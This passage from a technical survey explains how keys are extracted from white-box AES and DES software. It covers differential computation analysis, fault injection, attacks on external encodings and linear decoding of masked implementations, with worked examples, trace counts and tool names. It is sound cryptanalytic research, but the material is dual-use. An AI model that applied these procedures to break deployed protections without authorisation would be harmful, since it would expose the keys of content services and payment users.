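4. The attacker sorts the traces by the predicted bit, subtracts the averages and notes the highest peak anywhere in the trace. They repeat this for the other seven bits and keep the highest peak of all.
5. After trying all 256 values of k, the attacker keeps the one with the highest peak, then moves on to the next key byte.

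The 4-bit toy cipher from the previous section shows how the sorting works. Suppose the program contains the bare table T(x) = S(x ⊕ 6), and one position in the trace holds the second-lowest bit of T(x). The attacker runs the program on all sixteen inputs. With the correct guess, 6, all eight traces in one pile have a 1 at this position and all eight in the other have a 0, so the averages differ by 1. The guess 1 puts four 1s and four 0s in each pile, so the averages are equal. None of the fifteen wrong guesses produces a difference of more than 0.5 here.

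As in power analysis, a correct guess for one key byte produces a peak even if the attacker knows nothing about the other fifteen. The attacker can therefore replace one search of 2¹²⁸ guesses with 16 searches of 256. An attacker who sees only the final output can't confirm bytes one at a time, because a key with only one wrong byte gives an output that looks as random as any other.

The attacker must be able to run the program between a few dozen and a few thousand times and must know either the real inputs or the real outputs. An attacker who knows the outputs applies the same method to the last round, then works back from the last round key to the original key.

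### Tests on public programs

The team tested the attack on programs that other people had published as puzzles or research code. *White-Box Cryptography* gives the number of traces for the four successful attacks:

| Program | Cipher and protection | Traces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyseur challenge, 2007 | DES, encoded tables | 65 | Under an hour, from download to key |
| Hack.lu challenge, 2009 | AES, tables without encodings | 16 | About 3 seconds per trace |
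| SSTIC challenge, 2012 | DES, tables without encodings | 16 | Under a second per trace |
| Klinec's version of Karroumi's design, 2013 | AES, encoded tables | 2,000, later 500 | Under 4 minutes with 500 traces |
| NoSuchCon challenge, 2013 | AES, 8-bit encodings and secret external encodings | Attack did not work | – |

Wyseur's challenge is a small program that takes eight bytes and prints their encryption, as the security blog Insinuator shows. It went unbroken for five years, until James Muir and a researcher using the name SysK each extracted the key in 2012. DCA took an hour to extract it, and most of that time was preparation. Once the process was automated, the team could extract the key from another program of the same design in seconds.

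The attack needed only 16 traces for the Hack.lu and SSTIC programs because their designers had left out the internal encodings, but both programs posed practical problems. The Hack.lu challenge was a Windows program that took typed input through a window, so the team ran it on Linux and simulated the keyboard and mouse. The SSTIC challenge was written in Python, and recording the whole Python system would have been slow, so the team changed a helper class inside the program to log its own values.

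Klinec's program is the best test of the 2002 encodings because it implements Karroumi's design, which is equivalent to that of Chow and colleagues. The first attempt used 2,000 traces and found 15 of the 16 key bytes, which left 256 possible keys. The team then changed the selection function to predict a value from halfway through the S-box calculation, and this revealed all 16 bytes with about 500 traces.

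The NoSuchCon program resisted DCA because of its external encodings. It took scrambled input and returned scrambled output, and it did not include the scrambling code. Without the real inputs or outputs, an attacker cannot compute the selection function. The team eventually extracted the key with an algebraic attack that required laborious reverse engineering. Because this program did not compute a standard cipher, the statement by Bos and Michiels that DCA works on every public white-box program is true only of programs that do.

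External encodings protect a program only if the attacker cannot see the unencoded inputs or outputs. The team also tested a version of Klinec's program with external encodings, and the attack worked about as well as before because the team knew the unscrambled inputs. A film service could scramble the input on its server, but the app has to produce a watchable film, so its user can see the real output and attack the last round. Many other uses require standard AES, which rules out external encodings.

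Teuwen also lists some proprietary DES and AES programs that the attack broke using 200 to 2,500 traces. He does not name them, so the list is weak evidence about commercial products.

### Why encodings leak

Bos and colleagues initially offered only an intuition for why their attack worked, which was that the encodings did not hide the correlations well enough. The attack works even though Chow and colleagues' tables are locally secure, meaning that every possible key fits an encoded table equally well. Local security depends on a secret encoding at the table's input, which can compensate for a wrong key guess. In the first round of a standard AES program, the attacker knows the input, so this protection is absent.

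The 2002 design encodes each nibble of the S-box output separately, which lets an attacker test guesses of the key byte. Sixteen input bytes lead to each value of a nibble, and encoding the nibble does not change which sixteen belong together. An attacker who guesses the right key byte can compute this grouping. A wrong guess usually gives a different grouping, which does not match the observed values under any nibble encoding. An encoding of the whole output byte could still hide the key, because for every guess there would be some 8-bit encoding that fits.

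A short calculation shows how much a nibble encoding leaks. For two bits that are each 1 half the time, the correlation is the share of cases in which they agree minus the share in which they differ. This is also the difference between the two averages in the attack. Now take a random 4-bit bijection and compare one of its output bits with one of its input bits. The output bit is 1 for exactly eight of the sixteen inputs, so it is one of C(16,8) = 12,870 equally likely functions. To have zero correlation, it must be 1 for four of the eight inputs where the input bit is 0, and for four of the eight where the input bit is 1. There are 70 ways to choose each four, so only 70 × 70 = 4,900 functions hide the input bit completely. The other cases follow in the same way:

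| Size of correlation | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,900 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 6,272 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1,568 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 128 | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% |

The encoding g from the toy cipher is a typical example. Six of the eight values whose second-lowest bit is 0 have an encoded form whose third-lowest bit is 1, compared with only two of the eight values whose second-lowest bit is 1. The encoded bit therefore averages 6/8 in the first group and 2/8 in the second, so its correlation with the original bit is 0.5 in size, even though g is a secret random relabelling.

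For a wrong key guess, the correlation between the predicted and recorded bits over all 256 input bytes is typically only about 0.06 in magnitude, so a value of 0.5 stands out clearly and 0.25 usually does too. The attacker also has many chances to find a leak, since there are four output bits for each nibble and eight S-box bits to predict.

Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and colleagues (2018), in *On the Ineffectiveness of Internal Encodings*, gave the first formal explanation of the attack. They also tested it on 10,000 randomly encoded AES tables, each with its own key byte and nibble encodings. The highest peak for the correct key byte was 1 in 55 tables, 0.75 in 2,804, 0.5 in 7,107 and 0.25 in the remaining 34. The attack ranked the correct byte first in all but three tables. In those three, the correct byte's peak was 0.25, and a wrong guess happened to match or slightly exceed it.

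Rivain and Wang (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Differential Computation Attacks against Internally-Encoded White-Box Implementations*, derived formulas for random encodings of any width. For a nibble encoding and a single predicted bit, their formula gives a 93% chance that the correct key byte ranks above all 255 others, and their simulations gave 97%. They also showed that the number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so detecting a leak half as strong takes about four times as many traces.

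### The effect of linear mixing

The calculation for nibbles leaves out the linear mixing that the 2002 design applies before the encodings. Each table outputs 32 bits, each of which is the exclusive-or of several S-box output bits before the nibble encodings are applied. This mixing would provide some protection on its own. If a recorded bit is the exclusive-or of two S-box bits, it agrees with each of them exactly half the time, so predicting either one gives a correlation of zero. Alpirez Bock and colleagues proved that the basic attack breaks a purely linear encoding only if at least one S-box bit passes through it unmixed, though possibly flipped.

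The nibble encodings that follow can undo some of this protection. An encoded bit depends irregularly on four mixed bits, and it generally has some correlation with many of their 15 exclusive-or combinations. If one of these combinations equals a single S-box bit, that bit can leak as in the calculation above.

With random mixing, the chance of this is 15 in 255, or 1 in 17, for any given nibble and S-box bit. A table has eight nibbles and the attacker can predict eight S-box bits, so there are 64 such pairs and nearly four expected leaks per key byte. With mixing alone, the same calculation gives about one leak, although it would be a perfect correlation. The number of leaks varies randomly between key bytes, which may be why the first attack on Klinec's program missed one byte out of sixteen.

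Attackers can also predict the mixed bits. Jakub Klemsa proposed a version of this in his thesis, and Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues developed it further. For each key guess, the attacker tries exclusive-or combinations of the S-box bits as well as the individual bits. There are 255 combinations, and one that matches any of the table's 32 mixed bits removes the effect of the mixing. Trying 34 combinations finds a match 99% of the time, so the attack takes about four times as long as the basic version.

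Even a bit that does not leak can help reveal the key. If the mixing hides the bit perfectly, the correlation for the correct key byte is exactly zero, while the correlations for wrong guesses vary a little around zero. In the tests on Klinec's program, the correct byte then often ranked last among the 256 candidates. An attacker who notices the same value at the bottom of several rankings has good reason to try it.

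### Delays, randomness and obfuscation

Most of the defences that smart-card makers developed against power analysis depend on random numbers. One defence inserts random delays, so that the same step occurs at a different point in each trace and averaging blurs the peaks. Relying on delays was already risky on smart cards. Kocher and colleagues reported in 1999 that several vulnerable products had passed security reviews because the reviewers had used naive methods to process the data. In software, the attacker can easily realign the traces by recording which instructions the program executes, along with the data, and matching the instructions across traces.

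Another defence combines intermediate values with fresh random numbers on every run, so that the recorded bits no longer correlate with the attacker's predictions. On a smart card, a protected circuit produces these numbers, but a white-box program has to get them from the device it runs on. Bos and Michiels point out that the attacker can switch off that source. The attacker could also make it return the same number every time.

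The designer can still put random data into the program when generating it, or have the program derive random-looking numbers from its input. Masking schemes for white-box programs use these values to split each secret bit into several shares, and breaking them requires more elaborate attacks.

Developers also commonly add code obfuscation and anti-debugging tricks, which make a program hard for a person to read, but DCA does not require anyone to read it. Teuwen applied the attack to an ordinary AES program compiled with M/o/Vfuscator2, a tool that makes programs extremely hard to follow. He cut the traces from 4 megabits to 6.6 kilobits, mainly by discarding positions that hardly varied between runs, and then needed only 20 to 30 traces to find the key. Some programs try to detect recording tools and refuse to run, but Bos and colleagues expected the tools to become harder to detect as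 well.

### Wider encodings and stronger attacks

The analysis of nibbles suggests encoding whole bytes instead. If a random 8-bit encoding covers the entire S-box output, the attacker has no grouping of inputs to test, and every key guess fits equally well. In simulations by Rivain and Wang, the attack on the S-box output succeeded only 0.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Teuwen had given wide encodings as an example of where DCA fails.

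Byte encodings require much larger tables, which is why the 2002 design used nibbles. With 8-bit encodings throughout, the exclusive-or tables within its rounds would grow from 221 kilobytes to about 57 megabytes. Designers could reuse tables to save space, but Teuwen warns that this also reuses the encodings and makes other attacks possible. Bos and colleagues suggested using byte encodings only in the first and last rounds, where attackers using DCA normally look for the key.

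Rivain and Wang showed that byte encodings fail even without such shortcuts, because the attacker can choose a different value to predict. One of the bytes that comes out of MixColumns in the first round is

s = S(x₁ ⊕ k₁) ⊕ S(x₂ ⊕ k₂) ⊕ 02·S(x₃ ⊕ k₃) ⊕ 03·S(x₄ ⊕ k₄)

The attacker keeps x₃ and x₄ fixed, so the last two terms add up to an unknown constant. This constant doesn't affect the attack, because adding it before a random encoding only gives another random encoding. The rest of the sum depends on two input bytes and two key bytes. Each value of s now comes from 256 different pairs of input bytes, so the pairs again form groups that only the right guess reproduces. Each search has to try 65,536 pairs of key bytes, and eight searches cover the whole key, for a total of about 524,000 guesses.

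Rivain and Wang tested this on a variant of the NoSuchCon program that had byte encodings but no external encodings. People had believed it would resist DCA. The correlations were much weaker than with nibble encodings, since a byte encoding can produce correlations as small as 1/64. After 1,800 traces, peaks of about 6/64 rose above the noise, and the correct pair of key bytes ranked first for four of the eight predicted bits.

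Their *collision attack* needed only 60 traces for the same two key bytes. Like the earlier collision attack on the 2002 tables, it relies on encodings preserving which values are equal. The attacker compares the runs in pairs and, for each key guess, predicts which pairs should have the same hidden byte s. They then look for a position in the traces where the recorded values match in exactly those pairs. Sixty runs make 1,770 pairs, and s should match in about seven of them. For the correct guess, the predicted and recorded matches agree perfectly whatever the encoding is. In the experiment, the correct guess had a correlation of 1, while the next best reached 0.5 and most others stayed at or below about 0.25.

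Rivain and Wang also tried mutual information analysis, which measures how much one value reveals about another without assuming any particular relationship between them. The attack needed 115 traces, or 70 in an improved version.

Widening the encodings is therefore a poor defense. Each extra bit at least quadruples the size of an exclusive-or table, but Rivain and Wang estimate that it multiplies the number of traces needed for the collision attack by only about 1.4. With 16-bit encodings, a single exclusive-or table would take up more than 8 gigabytes. Rivain and Wang expected a few hundred traces to still be enough, although scaling up from their experiment gives closer to a thousand. The attacker would also have to guess more than two key bytes at once, which makes the computation much heavier, but the program would already be far too large to use.

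All these results concern randomly chosen encodings. Castelnovi and Houzelot (2024), in *On the (Im)possibility of Preventing Differential Computation Analysis with Internal Encodings*, looked for specific encodings that leak nothing. They found that no 4-bit encoding protects the S-box output against this kind of attack. Random 8-bit encodings do protect it, and choosing them more carefully only weakens the protection. For the MixColumns output, they found a class of 8-bit encodings that stops standard DCA. But the correlations for the correct key guess still differ from those for wrong guesses, and they adapted the attack to exploit this. They conclude that encodings of a practical size cannot protect AES against DCA and its variants without some other defence.

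## Differential fault analysis, which finds keys from deliberate errors

In differential fault analysis (DFA), a white-box attacker finds the key by changing a program's intermediate values, whereas differential computation analysis only reads them. The attacker runs the cipher twice on the same input, once normally and once with a deliberate change, called a fault, to an intermediate value. The differences between the correct and faulty outputs give information about the key.

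This method also began with hardware. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton announced in 1996 that computing errors could reveal the keys of public-key systems such as RSA, and Biham and Shamir soon extended the idea to DES and other secret-key ciphers. *Attacking an obfuscated cipher by injecting faults* (Jacob, Boneh and Felten, 2002) used the method to extract a key from software protected by a commercial obfuscation tool. *Unboxing the White-Box* (Sanfelix, Mune and de Haas, 2015) applied standard fault attacks to the same public programs that Bos and colleagues had just tested with DCA.

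### How one wrong byte exposes four key bytes

A good place for a fault in AES-128 is just before the last MixColumns, which comes in the ninth round. Suppose the attacker changes the first byte of a column there by an unknown amount ε. MixColumns is linear, so the errors in the column's four new bytes do not depend on the data. They are

2ε, ε, ε, 3ε

where 2, 1, 1 and 3 are public multipliers from MixColumns. AddRoundKey leaves these differences alone. The last SubBytes distorts each one separately, and ShiftRows moves the four bytes to four different columns. The cipher ends before another MixColumns can spread the errors further, so exactly four of the 16 output bytes are wrong.

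Dusart, Letourneux and Vivolo (2002), in *Differential Fault Analysis on A.E.S*, work through an example in which ε is 1E:

| Output byte | Hidden difference before the last SubBytes | Correct output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3C (2 × 1E) | 39 | DE |
| 14th | 1E | 6A | 3B |
| 11th | 1E | 85 | C2 |
| 8th | 22 (3 × 1E) | FB | 62 |

The attacker sees only the two outputs. They test a guess for a byte of the last round key by working backwards through the key addition and the S-box. The correct key byte for the first position is D0. Removing it from 39 and DE gives E9 and 0E. The inverse S-box maps these to EB and D7, which differ by 3C. The correct key bytes for the other three positions give differences of 1E, 1E and 22, so the four differences fit the pattern. With wrong key bytes, the differences usually fit no value of ε.

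One output byte alone gives little information, because 127 of the 255 possible errors could explain it. In the example, requiring a single ε to explain all four bytes left 31 possible errors and 62 possible values for the first key byte. Dusart and colleagues needed five faults to determine the four key bytes, or ten if they did not know which byte of the column each fault had hit.

Piret and Quisquater (2003), in *A Differential Fault Attack Technique against SPN Structures*, needed far fewer faults. A fault can hit any of the four bytes in a column and change it in 255 ways, so only 1,020 of the 255⁴ possible sets of differences fit the pattern. About one wrong guess in four million therefore passes, and a single fault should leave about 1,036 of the 2³² combinations of four key bytes. In their experiments the average was 1,046, and a second fault in the same column left only one candidate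 98% of the time. With two faults for each of the four columns, the attack takes eight in all. The attacker does not have to test every combination separately, because they can start with two key bytes and extend the surviving guesses one byte at a time.

An error one round earlier gives information about all 16 key bytes. The eighth round's MixColumns spreads it to four bytes, ShiftRows moves these to different columns, and the last MixColumns turns each of them into four errors. With two such faults, Piret and Quisquater never had more than 16 candidates left for the whole key, and in 77% of trials they had only one. *Grey-box attacks, four years later* (Teuwen, 2019) mentions a variant that needs a single fault, followed by a search of about 2³² steps.

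### From the last round key to the AES key

AES-128 builds its eleven round keys as a sequence of 44 four-byte words. Each new word is the exclusive-or of the word before it and the word four places back. For every fourth word, the preceding word first goes through a fixed public scrambling. Exclusive-or undoes itself, so the same rule also gives earlier words from later ones. In the example above, the last two words of the last round key are E13F0CC8 and B6630CA6. Their exclusive-or is 575C006E, the last word of the round key before it. Repeating this process for ten rounds recovers the first round key, which is the AES key itself.

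AES-192 and AES-256 have keys longer than one round key, so after recovering the last round key, the attacker removes the last round and attacks the one before it. Giraud and Thillard reduced the number of faults needed to two for AES-192 and three for AES-256 (*Piret and Quisquater's DFA on AES Revisited*, 2010). Attacking a program that decrypts with AES-128 takes one step fewer, because its final round adds the first round key, which is the AES-128 key itself.

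### The simpler equation for DES

In DES the attacker can see the error directly. DES splits its block into two halves, and each round applies a function F to one half and the round key, then combines the result with the other half by exclusive-or. A fault in round 15 changes R₁₅, one of the halves that enter the last round. DES also outputs R₁₅ as half of its result, so the attacker knows both the correct R₁₅ and the faulty R′₁₅. The other half of the output is R₁₆ = F(R₁₅, K₁₆) ⊕ L₁₅. Combining the correct and faulty versions removes the unknown L₁₅:

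R₁₆ ⊕ R′₁₆ = F(R₁₅, K₁₆) ⊕ F(R′₁₅, K₁₆)

The only unknown left is the 48-bit round key K₁₆. F contains eight S-boxes, each of which uses six key bits to compute four output bits. The attacker can therefore solve the equation one S-box at a time, trying at most 64 candidates for each.

A fault that misses its intended location could rule out the correct candidate, so Sanfelix and colleagues count how often each candidate fits instead of discarding those that fail once. In a sample run, the best candidate for every S-box fitted more than twice as often as the runner-up. The attacker then repeats the procedure one round earlier to find the rest of the key.

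### Why faults are easier in software

An attacker causes a fault in a smart card by disturbing its supply voltage or clock, or by exposing it to radiation, and usually cannot predict where the error will occur. A recent card may also destroy itself if it detects an attack, according to *Differential fault analysis on white box AES implementations* by the French security company Quarkslab. Hardware researchers have therefore tried hard to reduce the number of faults they need.

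In software, a fault is an edit to a program or its memory, and the attacker can make as many as they like. Charlès and Udovenko point out that the attacker can choose exactly which bit to change and that the change always succeeds. The attacker can also make several changes in one run and watch how each affects the later intermediate values.

Internal encodings do little to stop this. An attacker who overwrites an encoded byte doesn't know what hidden value the new byte represents, but the attacker doesn't need to know the error. The program's tables decode the altered value and carry its effects through to the output. The attacker needs only an output without external encodings and the ability to repeat a run on the same input, which can be unknown.

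The attacker doesn't even have to find the right place for the fault. Quarkslab's tool changes part of the program's tables, runs the program and counts the wrong output bytes:

- If no byte is wrong, the program did not use that part of the tables for this input.
- One wrong byte means that the error came after the last MixColumns.
- Four wrong bytes in one of the expected patterns are probably usable.
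- If all 16 are wrong, the error came too early or disrupted something else.

A white-box program typically takes up one to four megabytes but uses only a small part of that for any one input. The tool therefore starts by altering large blocks, then narrows its search to the parts being used.

### Results on public and commercial programs

Sanfelix and colleagues tried both fault attacks and their own version of the memory-trace attack on the five public programs:

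| Program | Cipher | Faults | Traces for the memory-trace attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyseur challenge, 2007 | DES | 40 | 60 |
| Hack.lu challenge, 2009 | AES | 90 | 16 |
| SSTIC challenge, 2012 | DES | 60 | 16 |
| Klinec's version of Karroumi's design, 2013 | AES | 80 | 2,000 |
| NoSuchCon challenge, 2013 | AES with external encodings | Attack did not work | Attack did not work |

The Hack.lu and SSTIC programs have no internal encodings, so a few traces were enough to break them. Klinec's encodings raised the number of traces needed to 2,000, but breaking his program took no more faults than breaking the Hack.lu one.

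Quarkslab's results support this. A variant of the NoSuchCon program without external encodings had resisted standard DCA, but the fault attack found its key in 5.3 seconds, after about 420 runs. The attack on Klinec's program took under three minutes and about 5,800 runs when the tool was given no information about where to look. A challenge from the CHES 2016 conference was harder because many faults produced the right output pattern without leading to a valid key. By collecting more faults, the tool found the key in 100 seconds, after 20,000 runs.

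Quarkslab failed to break one implementation of Xiao and Lai's design, a program written in Go. It could not tell whether the cause was the design or the complicated way Go programs run. The design is a plausible cause because each of its encodings covers two bytes, so changing an encoded value would usually alter both hidden bytes.

Teuwen, who helped develop DCA, says he usually tries fault analysis first. It is fast because it needs no recordings, and it gives no false positives. DCA only ranks candidate keys, so the attacker still has to check the best one. This is a drawback when keys are hard to check. One public challenge replaced the 15 related round keys of AES-256 with 15 unrelated ones, for a total of 1,920 secret bits. Quarkslab recovered all of them in a minute by attacking one round after another.

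The evidence on commercial products is consistent but hard to verify. Sanfelix and colleagues found a number of them vulnerable during security assessments, and Quarkslab reports success against every commercial program it tried, but neither names the products. According to the cryptographer David Wong's notes on a workshop talk, Marc Witteman reported that fault analysis had broken almost every white-box program his team tested, except those with external encodings.

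### Attacks on external encodings

External encodings looked like a reliable defence because they prevent the attacker from computing the difference between the correct and faulty outputs. Sanfelix and colleagues wrote that fault attacks on encoded outputs were "not feasible", but advised against relying on encodings alone. Payment card transactions can't use external encodings anyway, because the cryptogram must be in a standard format.

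A weak external encoding adds little protection. If the program XORs its output with a secret constant, the attack finds the last round key XORed with that constant. Quarkslab explains that the attacker can then remove this round and attack the previous one, where the constant has no effect. This gives the attacker a true round key, from which they can calculate the AES key and the constant.

Clavier's *Secret External Encodings Do not Prevent Transient Fault Analysis* had challenged the defence more generally in 2007. It introduced attacks that use *ineffective* faults, which leave the output unchanged. For example, if an attacker forces a bit to 0 and the output stays the same, the bit may already have been 0. The attacker can tell whether the output changed even when it is encoded.

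Amadori, Michiels and Roelse (2019), in *A DFA attack on White-box implementations of AES with external encoding*, broke a specific and common type, in which a separate secret bijection encodes each output byte. Their attack works backwards through the cipher:

1. The attacker runs the program on many inputs to find sets in which one output byte takes all 256 values while two others stay fixed.
2. They inject errors in round 9. The hidden differences still follow the 2, 1, 1, 3 pattern, and comparing how the encoded bytes change together gives the same kind of information that Billet and colleagues took from the tables in 2004. The mathematics of that attack then recovers each encoding, except for an unknown multiplier and an unknown constant.
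3. Errors in round 8 reveal the missing values. A direct search would take 2⁶⁴ steps, but the attacker can split each equation in two, store the results for one side and look for matches on the other. Eight faults left a single solution, which took about five minutes to find.
4. The attacker can now decode the state near the end of the cipher. An ordinary fault attack on round 7 gives the round-8 key, which leads back to the AES key.

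The whole attack takes fewer than 2³² runs, including about 2³¹ to find suitable inputs and about a million for the remaining steps.

Quarkslab later released *Dark Phoenix*, a tool for this attack, and used it on the original NoSuchCon program, which had resisted both gray-box attacks in 2015. The tool found the key in about two minutes with over a million faults. The attack relied on Quarkslab's existing understanding of the program, which let it run each round separately and presumably avoid the long search for inputs.

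The tool handles only 8-bit encodings. Chow and colleagues proposed external encodings that also mix all 128 bits of the block, and Amadori and colleagues left stronger encodings of this kind for future work. The algebraic attack of Billet and colleagues normally requires someone to reverse-engineer the program by hand, so in 2020 Amadori and colleagues worked on automating it in *Automating the BGE Attack on White-Box Implementations of AES with External Encodings*.

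### Detecting, correcting and scrambling errors

A designer who cannot hide the output can try to stop the program from releasing faulty outputs. Hardware usually does this by computing everything twice and comparing the results. *A Biased Fault Attack on the Time Redundancy Countermeasure for AES* describes a version that repeats each round and compares the results before continuing. To get past this check on a chip, an attacker has to cause the same error in both computations.

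This protection has a high overhead. According to *MIFA* (2026), designers typically duplicate only the final rounds, which they consider the most vulnerable, so attacks on deeper rounds force them to duplicate more rounds. In one case this raised the overhead from roughly 5/80 to 8/80. Another approach is a cipher designed to resist fault analysis by itself. Baksi and colleagues proposed one called DEFAULT, but later studies refuted its security claim.

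Comparing two results is a much weaker defence in software. Sanfelix and colleagues explain that an attacker who can see both can copy the faulty one over the correct one, and the check then passes. They suggested that the program could instead carry checksums along with its encoded data, or use encodings that spread every fault over a larger part of the state, so that the standard equations no longer apply. Nobody had tested either idea thoroughly.

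Masking does not solve the problem either, as *Masking Does Not Protect Against Fault Attacks* (Boscher and Handschuh, 2007) argues. If the shares of a secret bit combine by exclusive-or, flipping one share flips the bit, and the error remains when the program recombines the shares.

Charlès and Udovenko examined the hardware defences systematically in 2025, using a model that treats each countermeasure as an encryption scheme, and found new attacks on two of them. One, *linear fault recoding*, targets *error-detecting codes*, which store extra bits that must satisfy fixed relations. Suppose a program stores two bits a and b with a check bit c = a ⊕ b. Changing only a breaks the relation, and the program detects the error. But an attacker who records enough runs will notice that c always equals a ⊕ b, and can change a and c together. Linear fault recoding finds such relations automatically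 with linear algebra and needs no knowledge of the code. It also defeats the comparison of repeated computations, however many copies the program makes, because equality between copies is a linear relation.

Their other attack targets programs that correct errors instead of reporting them. A program that keeps three copies of a bit and takes a majority vote can correct one wrong copy. The attacker makes one copy permanently wrong, sees that the output is still correct, and leaves the change in place. An error in a second copy then gives the wrong value a majority. For a general error-correcting code, the attacker adds permanent faults one by one, keeping those that the program corrects, until it can't correct any more.

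This second attack fails if the program scrambles its output after detecting an error, because the attacker can't tell a scrambled output from an ordinary faulty one. Linear fault recoding can avoid the scrambling by producing errors that the program does not detect. Attackers can also exploit ineffective faults, which leave the output unchanged. If an attacker forces the bit a to 0 just before the program computes "a and b", the result changes only if both bits were 1, so the attacker learns something about them by seeing whether the output changes.

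Faults can also undermine defences against DCA, many of which surround the sensitive values with random-looking data. The attacker can flip the recorded values one at a time and discard those that never affect the output.

Charlès and Udovenko conclude that no viable countermeasure yet stops automated fault attacks. Quarkslab had been more optimistic, writing that a designer who planned for it would not find it difficult to suppress or garble faulty outputs. A simple check can stop a tool that only looks for four wrong bytes, but Quarkslab also warned that the designer has to hide the check from anyone who reverse-engineers the program. Charlès and Udovenko's model leaves out obfuscation, so it doesn't measure how long hiding the check would delay an attacker. In the experience of Sanfelix and colleagues, full protection against analysis and tampering can add two to four weeks to an attack.

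## Masking and shuffling, and the algebraic attacks on them

DCA extracts keys because single recorded bits correlate with a bit the attacker can predict. Smart-card makers deal with the same problem by masking, which splits every secret bit into several random-looking shares. White-box designers borrowed masking, but attackers found that they could recombine the shares with simple linear algebra. Designers then looked for splitting methods that linear algebra could not undo.

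*Attacks and Countermeasures for White-box Designs* (Biryukov and Udovenko, 2018) divides the protection of a program into two tasks. *Value hiding* protects the intermediate values from an attacker who analyses recordings without studying the program's design. *Structure hiding* conceals which part of the program does what, so that the attacker cannot simplify the code, find the values that belong together or remove the random numbers. Masking and shuffling are methods of value hiding, so a program that uses them still needs structure hiding.

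### Linear masking

Ishai, Sahai and Wagner published the standard scheme for hardware in 2003. It replaces a secret bit x with n shares whose exclusive-or is x:

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ

The first n − 1 shares are random, and the program chooses the last one so that all n sum to x. Anyone who sees fewer than n shares learns nothing about x, because the missing shares could make x either 0 or 1.

The program has to compute the cipher without ever recombining the shares. The designer first writes the cipher as a circuit of gates that work on single bits, mainly exclusive-or (XOR) and AND. The AND of two bits, written x·y, is 1 only if both are 1. The designer then replaces each gate with a *gadget*, a small group of gates whose inputs and outputs are shares. An XOR gadget combines the first share of x with the first share of y, the second with the second, and so on. An AND gadget multiplies every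 share of x by every share of y. With three shares, an AND gadget has 21 gates. It computes nine products, distributes them over three output shares, and adds three fresh random bits, each in two places, so that they cancel in the total but disguise the partial sums.

DCA on single bits fails against this scheme. A *higher-order* attack can still succeed by combining n recorded values and correlating the result with the prediction, but the attacker has to search for the n values that are the shares. A stretch of 1,000 recorded values contains about 166 million sets of three and 8 trillion sets of five. Biryukov and Udovenko reduce the search by storing the sums of smaller sets in a table and looking for matches, which roughly halves the exponent. Even so, a designer can quickly make this attack impractical by adding shares.

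### Linear decoding analysis

The attacker does not have to guess where the shares are. Suppose a program uses three shares, and the attacker records them in six runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the right guess for a key byte, the selection function predicts exactly the last row, 000101. The attacker therefore needs to find out whether any of the recorded rows add up to the predicted one. This is a system of linear equations:

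M·z = s

Each column of the matrix M contains one recorded value over all the runs, s is the prediction for one key guess, and z is an unknown binary vector that marks which columns to add. Gaussian elimination solves Mz = s by eliminating one unknown at a time. Unrelated columns do no harm, because their entries in z can be zero. The method works for any number of shares, as long as the matrix contains all of them.

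Six runs are too few to trust the answer. If the matrix has m columns, those columns can produce at most 2ᵐ different sums, while T runs allow 2ᵀ predictions. A wrong guess that behaves like a random prediction therefore passes with probability at most 2^(m−T). In the example this is 1/8, so about 32 of the 255 wrong values for the key byte would pass. With 30 more runs than columns, this bound falls to about one in a billion.

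Biryukov and Udovenko published this attack in 2018. Goubin, Paillier, Rivain and Wang found it independently and called it *linear decoding analysis*; they had used it against the winning entry of the 2017 AES contest. For m columns, it takes about m^2.8 steps, plus a smaller amount of work for each key guess. With 1,000 columns, that is about 250 million steps, regardless of the number of shares. A whole program may have millions of intermediate values, so attackers usually apply the method to one *window* (a stretch of neighbouring values in the trace) at a time. This works because programs tend to compute the shares of a bit close together.

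The attack depends on exact recordings. Power measurements from a smart card contain noise, so some of the equations would be wrong, and the attacker wouldn't know which. Solving linear equations with unknown errors is a hard problem called *learning parity with noise*, and the best known algorithms take exponential time. In software, the attacker reads every bit correctly, so a defence that works well on a chip fails.

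### Adding a product

Since the attack relies on linear equations, Biryukov and Udovenko proposed a scheme with a non-linear decoding formula:

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂·x₃

The product x₂·x₃ is 1 in a quarter of cases, so x₁ equals x in the other three quarters. No sum of the shares equals x more often than that. Linear decoding fails because it needs a sum that equals x in every run.

The gadgets also have to avoid creating such a sum during the computation, and Biryukov and Udovenko proved that theirs do. For any fixed input, every sum of intermediate values, apart from trivial constants, takes each of the values 0 and 1 with probability at least 1/16, depending on the random bits. It therefore cannot match a value that the attacker computes from the input. The protection makes the circuit much larger, because each XOR gate becomes 33 gates and each AND gate becomes 43. Every gadget also uses six random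 bits.

Ordinary DCA still breaks the scheme because the share x₁ agrees with x three times out of four, a correlation of 0.5 that is easy to detect. Biryukov and Udovenko therefore suggested adding linear masking on top, which would split each of the three shares again, but they did not work out or analyse the combination.

The product also gives only limited protection against linear algebra, because an attacker can multiply every pair of recorded values and add the results to the matrix as extra columns. One of these columns is x₂·x₃, so the decoding formula is again a sum of columns. This method is called *higher-degree* decoding. For a window of 50 values, adding the pairs increases the matrix from 50 columns to 1,275, and adding products of three values increases it to 20,875. In general, an attack on products of d values in a window of m values takes about m^(2.8d) steps, so the designer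 needs formulas with longer products.

Higher-degree decoding also defeats a combination of masking and lookup tables. Suppose a designer splits each bit into linear shares, encodes each share as eight bits with a random non-linear encoding, and does all the computation in tables. No single encoded value would correlate with a prediction, and recovering a share could require products of up to eight bits. Searching all such products in a large window would be infeasible, but the attacker can tell from the tables which eight bits belong together and so needs only the 256 possible products within each group.

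### Dummy shuffling

In *Dummy Shuffling against Algebraic Attacks in White-box Implementations* (2021), Biryukov and Udovenko took a second idea, shuffling, from smart cards. A card can perform identical operations, such as the 16 S-box lookups of an AES round, in random order, so that an attacker does not know which measurement belongs to which key byte.

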